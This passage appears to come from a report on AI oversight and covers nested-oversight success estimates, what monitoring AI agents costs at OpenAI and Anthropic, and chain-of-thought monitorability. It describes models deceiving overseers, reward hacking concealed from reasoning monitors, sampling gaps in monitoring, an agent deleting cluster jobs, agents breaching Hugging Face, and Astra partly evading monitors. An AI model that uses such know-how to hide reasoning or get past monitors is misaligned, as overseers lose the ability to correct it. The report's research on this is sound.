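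Adding more models doesn't keep helping. The overall success rate is 56% with three steps and 52% with four. Each of the four steps succeeds 85% of the time, but the developer needs all four to succeed.

Whether nesting helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. In the next table, the capability gap stays at 400 points and both slopes stay at 1.

| Overseer's lead over an equally capable system | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
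|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In the top row, the overseer is behind at every step, however small. Dividing the gap into more steps only makes it play more games that it will probably lose, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best here. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, or roughly one step for every 174 points of capability gap. For a gap of 1,500 points the formula gives 8.6, so the best whole number is nine.

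Nesting matters more when the gap is large. If the overseer has a 400-point lead over an equally capable system but the target is 1,000 Arena points ahead, a single check succeeds only 3% of the time. Five steps raise this to 25%, still much lower than the 58% possible with a gap of 400. In some of the cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, nesting raised the success rate from about 5% to about 95%, but the overseer in those cases has a very large advantage over equally capable systems.

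When the slopes differ, the steps are no longer equally difficult, because the overseer's lead changes by (*a* − *b*) × *D*/*n* from each step to the next. In a game like Mafia, where the overseer's slope is steeper, the later steps are easier, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code the later steps are harder, and Engels and colleagues found that two steps were best over a range of gaps. Beyond that range, the developer would do better to check the target directly.

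The calculation also assumes that suitable models exist at every level. A five-step chain needs four models between the first overseer and the target, and the developer has to finish checking each one before using it to check the next. A developer that releases a new flagship every few months may not have time for this.

### Estimates for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues combined these calculations with their measured slopes. They chose the best number of steps for each game and assumed that neither side's rating would plateau. These are their estimates for a target 400 Arena points ahead of the first overseer.

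| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The slopes don't explain the order of these results. Wargames has favourable slopes and the lowest success rate, slightly below that of Backdoor Code, where the slopes are unfavourable. A steep slope means the overseer will gain ground if both sides improve equally, but it doesn't measure how far behind the overseer starts.

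The 51.7% for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking answers at random, although it is much the highest of the estimates. Engels and colleagues say that random players almost never win the other games, which seems doubtful for Mafia. If every vote removed one of the remaining players at random, the villagers would have two votes before they lost, and they would find the mafioso in 38% of games if play began with a vote or 47% if it began at night. On that assumption, the estimate of 13.5% is worse than guessing, which is possible if a skilled mafioso persuades the villagers to suspect one another.

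Engels and colleagues report that estimated success rates fall further as the gap grows, quickly approaching zero beyond about 1,000 Arena points. Debate is an exception, levelling off near 50% because the judge can guess correctly by chance.

All of these figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The most and least capable models in the experiment were only 274 Arena points apart, so no overseer faced a system 400 points ahead of it. In Backdoor Code, the result depends heavily on this extrapolation. The weakest overseers still won about half their games against the strongest systems, at the largest gap tested. For a single check by one of those overseers to succeed only 10% of the time at a 400-point gap, the overseen system's rating in the game would have to rise by about 380 points over the remaining 126 Arena points, a slope of about 3.

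Engels and colleagues don't state the first overseer's Arena rating, so the estimate could instead refer to a stronger first overseer, whose target would be even further beyond the models in the experiment. Either way, the 10% depends on the steep slope continuing. That slope came from models getting better at writing working code, which has a natural limit, so the figure could easily be too pessimistic.

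These success rates would fall far short of the safety expected of other dangerous technologies even if the true rates were much higher. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors to have less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage each year. For a single check to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, the overseer would need a lead of 1,600 Elo points.

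The comparison is inexact because the overseen system in the games always tries to get past the overseer, whereas a real system might never try. If only one system in a thousand did, a 90.6% chance that oversight fails would become an overall risk of about 0.09%. Much of that safety would come from how the developer had trained the system, and relatively little from the overseer.

### How far the results apply to real oversight

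Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive rather than training them to. They would have preferred trained adversaries, but many of the models were proprietary, so they couldn't retrain them. They warn that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. If the more capable models have skills that a short instruction doesn't bring out, prompting may understate their abilities most, and the flat slopes in Debate and Wargames would be misleading. The overseers had no special training either, so a developer that trained its monitors could do better than these results suggest.

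The games are also much simpler than the work they represent. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, while real flaws can span several files. Engels and colleagues suggest next measuring the slopes in more realistic settings, including control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model were working against its developer.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer results address only part of the same question. *Game Arena* includes 31,472 games of Werewolf, the same game as Mafia. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest overall ratings and did well both as werewolves and as the villagers hunting them, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. This fits the finding that some models are better than others at both detecting and deceiving. It doesn't show which skill rises faster with general ability, so the evidence of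 a steeper slope for overseers still comes only from older models.

The ratings also don't show how well people would do, because they compare language models only with one another. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes the same limitation in an earlier set of ratings for Mafia. A model and an engineer overseeing together might do much better than the model alone, or the engineer might add little when both models are far more capable than the people supervising them.

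The nested estimates also assume that the steps are independent. In the worked example, each of the four steps had a 15% chance of failure, which gave an overall success rate of 52%. If the failures are linked, that rate could be quite different. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which concerns training labels assembled from a model's answers to smaller problems, gives bounds that apply here too. The chance of at least one error can't be lower than the chance of the most likely error or higher than the sum of all the chances. The overall success rate for the four-step chain could therefore be anywhere between 40% and 85%.

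For given step success rates, a nested chain is most reliable when all its steps fail in the same circumstances. One failed step is enough to break the chain, so other steps failing at the same time cause no additional losses. The chain is least reliable when each step has its own weakness and the failures never coincide. Shared blind spots are bad for a developer that wants several monitors to cover for one another, but they can make a nested chain more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates would predict.

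A more serious problem is that winning an oversight game does not make the overseen model trustworthy. An overseer can catch a model hiding a flaw, but the developer still has to correct whatever made the model do it before that model can check the next one. If the correction is incomplete, the model may not report faults it is able to find when it becomes the overseer. Its oversight rating would not reveal this, because Engels and colleagues measured that rating while the model was trying to win as an overseer. They suggest studying real chains, in which researchers train each model on the judgements of a weaker one and then use it to supervise the next.

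## What monitoring costs and whether cheaper compute pays for it

In Engels and colleagues' games, every overseer checked every case. A developer has to pay for each check, so it may check only some of its agents' work or use a cheaper model for the checks. Falling compute prices ought to make these compromises unnecessary, but they also make it cheaper to run more agents, whose work also needs checking.

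### The cost of a check

Developers measure what a model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. The compute bill for a monitor is roughly

monitoring compute = tokens in the work × share of the work covered × monitor's price per token.

If the monitor reasons before it gives a score, the developer also pays for the tokens it writes, which usually cost more than the tokens it reads. People then have to look at what the monitor flags, which adds

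human review = number of flags × cost of reviewing each one.

*Monitoring overhead* is the compute spent on monitoring as a share of the compute being monitored. It leaves out human review.

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 billion tokens a week at $10 per million, and a monitor reads them all at $2 per million. The monitor raises 50 flags a week, and each costs $100 in reviewer time. In the table below, all compute gets ten times cheaper each year, and the company responds by running ten times as many agents.

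| Each week | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of agent work | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Compute for the agents | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Compute for the monitor | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Flags | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Human review | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The overhead is 20% throughout. If the company didn't add any agents, its monitoring bill would fall to $2,000 after a year, but the overhead would still be 20% because cheaper compute would cut the agents' bill by the same proportion, to $10,000.

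A reviewer's hour costs as much as before even as compute gets cheaper, so by the second year human review costs five times as much as the agents' compute.

### The discount for an older monitor

The overhead falls only if the monitor gets cheaper relative to the system it checks. One way to do this is to hold the monitor's ability fixed while the system improves. Suppose the newest model always costs the same per token, while the price of any fixed level of ability falls tenfold a year. If a monitor as capable as the newest model starts with an overhead of 20%, holding its ability fixed cuts the overhead to 2% after a year and 0.2% after two, but the monitor falls another year behind the newest model each year.

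The success rates in the next table come from the earlier illustrative model, with compute growing fivefold a year.

| How far the monitor is behind | Overhead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the flagship | 20% | 50% |
| Six months | 6.3% | 40% |
| One year | 2% | 31% |
| Two years | 0.2% | 17% |

A developer that always uses last year's level of ability stays in the third row and gets the same 90% discount regardless of the price per token.

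A cheaper, weaker monitor can be the better choice when the overhead must be small. With an overhead of 2%, a developer could use its best model to check a tenth of the work and catch 5% of all faults, or use a model at the year-old level of ability to check everything and catch 31%. With an overhead of 20%, its best model could check everything and catch 50%. The weaker monitor could read everything ten times for the same 20%, but the extra readings would help only with faults that it can find by trying again.

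The size of the discount depends on how fast prices fall, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI calculated in March 2025 that the price per token of matching a given test score had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It measures the cost of running a whole test, which seems the better guide here because newer models often write much more reasoning for each task, which can cancel out a lower price per token. A monitor one year behind would have an overhead of 4% if prices fell fivefold a year, and 0.4% if they fell fiftyfold.

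These prices are for a given level of ability, and developers get much of the saving by switching to newer, smaller models. A developer that has spent a year establishing that it can trust a particular model would have to start again if it switched, so it benefits only from cheaper chips and more efficient software for running that model. If those halve the cost each year, the overhead falls from 20% to 10% and then 5%, but the monitor still falls behind the systems it oversees just as quickly.

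An old model may cost more than its successor. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for the original GPT-4 in 2023, and $1.25 for GPT-5 in 2025. The estimate of a tenfold annual saving is therefore optimistic for the developers with the strongest reason to keep an old monitor.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

OpenAI has mostly chosen not to save money on monitoring. In March 2026 it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, and it also had older models check the same work. The monitor reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning.

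The best public estimate of monitoring's compute overhead comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), published after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and evaluation runs that used tools. The new system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use with tools of Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

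The 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work made up a quarter of OpenAI's inference compute, monitoring would add 5% to the total. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its compute goes to monitored work.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended this kind of monitoring to customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all tool use in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, at a "significant compute cost" that it doesn't quantify. OpenAI treats training as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Monitoring also gives OpenAI information for improving later models.

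Anthropic relied much more on sampling. The security blog ai.rud.is summarized the company's risk report for February to July 2026 in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors checked after the event. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, which was given only the monitored model's outputs, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was also given the inputs. Neither was Anthropic's flagship model, Mythos 5.

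| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling reduces recall in the same proportion as it reduces cost. If a monitor would catch 80% of the faults in the work it reads, but reads only 0.2% of the work, it catches 0.16% of all faults. Sampling is still a reasonable way to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but a poor way to catch a rare and serious one. If a common fault appears in 1% of a million pieces of work, a 0.2% sample of 2,000 pieces will contain about 20 cases for the monitor to find.

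According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If ten runs each had an independent 0.2% chance of being sampled, the chance that the monitor would read at least one is about 2%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) reports that the company has since extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The company acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

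Some of the gaps had little to do with the price of compute, because the traffic never reached a monitor. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an employee's AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic wasn't logging the employee's use of AI, so it learned of the agent only from the damage. In another, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors over nearly a year. The setting that turned them off also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged.

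### Light checks on everything, heavy checks on a few

A developer can avoid the choice between sampling and paying for a full reading by using two monitors in sequence. A very cheap one looks at all the work and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one. The overhead is then

light check + share passed on × heavy check,

with the cost of each check expressed as a share of the cost of the work it reads. If the light check costs 0.5%, the heavy one costs 20%, and the light check passes on 3% of the work, the total is 0.5% + 0.6%, or 1.1%.

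Anthropic outlined such a system in October 2024. A small model, such as Claude 3 Haiku, would scan content quickly, and a more advanced one, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would analyse anything suspicious. People would handle cases that needed human judgement.

The best-known reduction in monitoring overhead comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check whether users are getting prohibited help from a model, for instance with weapons. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the classifiers' compute overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis on the small share it flagged. If the intensive analysis still added 23% to the compute used for the traffic it read, a total overhead of 1% would allow it to read at most about 4% of the traffic.

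The light check can take very little extra compute if it reuses the overseen model's computation. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it is working on. An activation classifier is a small detector that developers train to recognise signs of trouble in those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

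Monitoring a model with a simple classifier that reads its activations takes little arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 200 billion operations for each one. A simple classifier reading 10,000 activations performs about 20,000, or one ten-millionth as many. Practical systems have more overhead because they may use larger classifiers and have to move the activations to wherever the classifiers run.

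Running a simple classifier on a model's activations should take a smaller share of the total computation as models grow, which is true of few other parts of oversight. Doubling a model's number of layers and the width of each layer gives it roughly eight times as many parameters, but only twice as many activations in each layer. The share of the arithmetic used by a classifier that reads one layer therefore falls by about three quarters. The developer still has to train classifiers for each new model, because the same pattern of activations can mean something different in another model.

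However, a light initial check doesn't guarantee a low overhead for the whole system. OpenAI's August monitoring system also starts with activation classifiers on every token, and its overhead was still roughly 20%. Most of that probably comes from the later stages, where automated investigators examine an agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the classifiers passed on a tenth of the work, and investigating it took twice as much compute as the work itself, the overhead would be 20%. A request for weapons instructions may be clear from a single conversation, but an investigator may have to follow an agent's work over many hours to tell a mistake from a breach.

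The light check also limits how many faults the system can catch. If it sends 90% of faults to the heavy check, and the heavy check catches 90% of those, the system catches 81% of all faults. Spending more on the heavy check could raise this to 90% at most. To catch more than that, the developer has to make the light check more sensitive, which also sends more clean work to the heavy check. Cheaper compute lets the developer tolerate more of these false alarms, but people still have to deal with any that the heavy check doesn't remove.

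### Human reviewers and outside evaluators

Anthropic's pipeline filters out false positives automatically and leaves about 50 cases a week for its researchers to review by hand, according to ai.rud.is. Suppose another company uses a monitor to check a million pieces of work a week, and its staff can also review 50 cases. Even if none of the work contained a fault, the false-positive rate after filtering could be no higher than 0.005% for staff to review every flag. If the work grew tenfold, the limit would fall to 0.0005%. The company would have to hire more reviewers, build a better filter or raise the threshold for a flag, which would make the monitor miss more faults.

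Anthropic ran into this limit when it checked the environments it trains its models in. By spring 2026, it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment the automated monitors flagged, and problems appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

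Anthropic also found that the reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more faults but will probably take more of the reviewers' time.

Computer security teams have struggled with the same problem for years. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that reviewing an agent's work often requires knowledge of its field. A reviewer at a bank may have to decide whether an agent that turned down a customer made a defensible judgement or discriminated, and general training in handling alerts isn't enough to decide that.

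When OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the research, safety and security teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A shortage of reviewers therefore delays research instead of letting faults through. This policy also gives staff a reason to want fewer alarms, which they could get from either a more accurate monitor or a less sensitive one.

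AI systems can take over more of the review, and a stronger model may well sort flags better than a tired person. But a developer that wants people to make the final decision in serious cases can't add reviewers as quickly as it can buy chips.

Outside evaluators have tighter budgets than developers and depend on them for access. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity with another model or a set of rules. It also wants them to have the model probe the test environment for weaknesses beforehand, ideally at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. These precautions are sensible, but they make each test more expensive for groups without a developer's supply of chips.

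Cheaper compute would help with those costs, but it can't provide access to internal models or records. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the organisation's first industry-wide risk assessment drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on information the companies had not made public. Testing a monitoring system also takes skilled people's time. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

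### Whether developers will keep paying

If a developer has a fixed number of chips and monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for all its work, it can do only 83% as much. That is a serious disadvantage in a race, but growth in compute soon makes up for it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the developer reaches any given level of output about six weeks later than it would without monitoring. If compute grows threefold, the delay is about two months. The delay doesn't grow from year to year as long as the overhead stays at 20%, and it is shorter if some of the work needs no monitoring.

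Six weeks can still matter to a company whose rivals release new models every few months. OpenAI also has to pay for the monitoring, and it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson called the 20% an internal research cost that OpenAI would not pass on to customers, but OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the company's effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

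The most obvious commercial reason to keep monitoring is to avoid the cost of an incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. On a fixed number of chips, a 20% monitoring overhead loses as much work in a year as a shutdown of almost nine weeks, so counting only the pauses, monitoring would have to prevent more than four a year to make up for that loss. But OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. A company whose agents damage someone else's systems may also face legal claims and lose customers.

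Customers have their own reasons to want monitoring, since an agent that deletes files or leaks data is a poor product, but they may be less willing to accept what monitoring requires. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. ai.rud.is expects this to drive away some customers in highly regulated industries. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that engineering budgets currently determine what gets monitored at companies that run agents built on other firms' models, although the level of risk should determine it. They recommend spending most on the riskiest uses, so that an agent checking loan applications is monitored much more closely than one summarising meetings.

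In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The compute was for research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, not for monitoring. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised amount and repeatedly turned down its requests.

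Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would quickly have shrunk relative to the company's other work, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in 2023. If a developer's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's supply is less than 1% of the supply three years later. A 20% monitoring overhead is a stronger commitment in this respect, because it grows with the monitored work. But a developer under pressure could keep the percentage and still reduce monitoring by deciding that less of its work needs it.

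## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

A monitor can judge only what it is shown, however much compute it has. If it is shown only an agent's actions, it has to guess their purpose. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test from a codebase. The test may have been out of date, or the agent may be trying to get its own faulty code to pass, and the deletion looks the same in both cases. But if the agent first wrote that the test was right and the bug was too hard to fix, a monitor that reads this reasoning only has to understand it to tell why the agent deleted the test.

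That sentence is part of the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Following a plan usually takes less skill than devising one, so a weak monitor can sometimes keep track of a much stronger model by reading the stronger model's written plan.

Language models write out their reasoning because some problems take more steps than a model can do in a single pass. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains, an ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100 in a current model, and then has to produce some text. To do more steps, it writes an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Developers adopted this method to make models more capable, and its usefulness for oversight was a coincidence.

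An early study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger reasoning model's chain of thought and detect when that model was cheating on programming tasks. It also found that if training uses such a monitor to penalise incriminating reasoning, the model can learn to leave its intentions out of its chain of thought and go on cheating.

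### How OpenAI tests monitorability

*Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a system's behaviour from the information available to it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a suite of 13 evaluations for measuring it. OpenAI's researchers also presented the suite in *Monitoring Monitorability* at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

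Some of the evaluations, which OpenAI calls intervention tests, change one thing in a model's surroundings and ask the monitor whether the change affected the model's behaviour. For example, researchers might add a hint to an exam question and see whether the monitor can tell that the model relied on it.

Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions in advance, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something about the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program solves the problem or only tricks the test.

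The score multiplies the monitor's recall by its true-negative rate, which is the share of clean cases it correctly leaves alone:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% scores 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.78. One that flags everything scores zero, because its true-negative rate is zero. One that flags cases at random with probability *p* scores *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half, so a score of 0.25 is no better than tossing a coin.

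The score doesn't depend on how common faults are, which makes it useful for comparing models. But when faults are rare, even a monitor with a high score may raise mostly false alarms.

Intervention tests also have to account for the fact that a model given a hint might have found the answer without it. If a model gets 40% of questions right without the hint and 70% with it, the hint can account for as few as 30 of every 70 correct answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore gives full marks to a monitor that attributes at least that minimum share of correct answers to the hint. A monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would also get full marks, so a high score is little evidence that a monitor avoids false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead scores monitors with OpenAI's product and leaves out interventions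 that change the model's output less than 5% of the time.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. OpenAI treats it as depending on both the model and the monitor, which seems right for the purpose of this report. A developer can raise a monitorability score by using a better monitor or by using a model whose reasoning is easier to follow, and compute affects the two differently.

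### What monitors gain from seeing the reasoning

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, whose full reasoning was available.

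The results varied with the kind of behaviour. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals when the model changes its judgement to please the user. A model can agree with someone without working anything out, which may be why its reasoning reveals so little.

A monitor's recall also becomes harder to measure as training makes models better behaved, because they misbehave less often in the evaluations. OpenAI's suite includes neutral tasks, in which the monitor predicts something harmless about how the model worked. OpenAI says it is an open question how well results on those tasks predict real failures.

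### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore improve oversight by giving the monitored model more inference compute, as long as the model uses it to write more reasoning. The simplest explanation is that a longer chain of thought contains more clues.

The effect of more reinforcement learning was harder to predict. Limits on time or tokens encourage a model to write less, and a model might learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards. But OpenAI rewards the final answer and doesn't punish the reasoning, so training should favour whatever reasoning helps the model succeed. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that it had looked at only two runs, and that much larger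 ones could still reduce monitorability.

Larger models posed a more obvious problem, because they do more computation for each token and so can do more of their thinking without writing it down. To measure this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and compared them at equal levels of capability.

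A developer could generally replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get about the same capability with higher monitorability. This takes more inference compute. Spending that extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model would give slightly more capability but much less monitorability. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

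The monitor also uses more compute, because it has more to read. The next table uses invented figures for a monitor with 10 billion parameters that reads all the reasoning once. Each model performs two operations per parameter for every token.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Tokens of reasoning | 2,000 | 16,000 |
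| Operations by the model | 4 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Operations by the monitor | 0.4 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| Monitoring overhead | 10% | 40% |

The small model uses twice as much compute as the large one, or about two and a half times as much with monitoring included. The user may also wait longer for an answer, which OpenAI didn't take into account.

The experiment has other weaknesses. OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and its medium-sized model was well off the trend, perhaps by chance. It also measured capability on the same sorts of task it used in training, so the tax might be higher on unfamiliar work.

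### More compute for the monitor

OpenAI also tested giving the monitor the extra compute. It had several monitors check the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, and varied how long each one reasoned. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and monitors that could reason did better when they reasoned for longer.

Increasing a monitor's reasoning effort raised its score faster when it could see the chain of thought of the model it was checking. OpenAI found this by testing monitors on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Some monitors saw only its chain of thought, some only its actions and answer, and some everything. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes the same pattern for a weak monitor checking a strong agent, as when a developer uses an old trusted model to monitor a new flagship.

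The deleted test shows why this might happen. A monitor that sees only the deletion can generate many explanations for it, and may still be unable to choose between them after another hour of computation. If it also has ten pages of the agent's reasoning, it can use that hour to find the passage where the agent decided what to do.

OpenAI's result suggests that extra inference compute improves a trusted model's monitoring more when it can read the monitored model's chain of thought. However, all the monitored models were from 2025, and the comparison between kinds of access covered only one of them.

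A monitor can also ask for more material. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The monitor gained less if it saw only the model's reply to the question. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more in their chains of thought.

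Follow-up questions fit well into a system that checks everything lightly and a few things heavily. Suppose a developer asked one round of questions about each piece of work flagged by its light check, and these pieces made up 3% of the total. If each round took as much compute as the work it was about, the questions would add 3% to compute use. OpenAI calls its results preliminary, and they depend on the model's reasoning continuing to reveal more than its answers.

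### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability as substantial. OpenAI reused its 2025 suite with some additions, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
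|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, where its reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, it scored lower on almost every evaluation. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three evaluations.

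It did not close in two others, one on destructive actions and one testing whether a patient's opinion affected Astra's answers to health questions. The opinion did shift the answers, but Astra's reasoning left it out and gave what looked like an independent justification, so more text doesn't help a monitor much.

Some of the differences came from flaws in the tests. On one evaluation, Astra's higher score for actions depended mostly on two cases in which a monitor had misread GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's final answers acknowledged hints more often in two evaluations, which OpenAI considers a real improvement.

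#### Reasoning without writing and control over what is written

Astra can also do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested both on mathematics problems with no written reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve problems that take a person 3.6 minutes half the time, while Astra could do the same for problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do a range of tasks without the written plan they used to require.

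Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. CoT-Control tests this by giving a model a problem and an arbitrary rule for its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such a rule would presumably also struggle to disguise its intentions. Scores were very low in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and that reinforcement learning had reduced such control more than tenfold in the models researchers examined.

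Six months later, the results were different. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking isn't directly comparable because longer reasoning is harder to control. Astra's control over its reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but was fairly confident that it had applied no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning.

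A model's ability to control its written reasoning is only an indirect warning sign that monitoring could fail. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on which rule the models had to follow and which monitorability test they took. A model's ability to avoid a word doesn't show that it has a plan or would conceal one.

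OpenAI tested this more directly by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, and some monitors failed. Monitors given Astra's actions as well as its reasoning usually did much better. OpenAI also gave Astra secret mathematics problems that it needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide essential reasoning inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be mostly limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, but the AISI result suggests that there are now more such tasks.

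#### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

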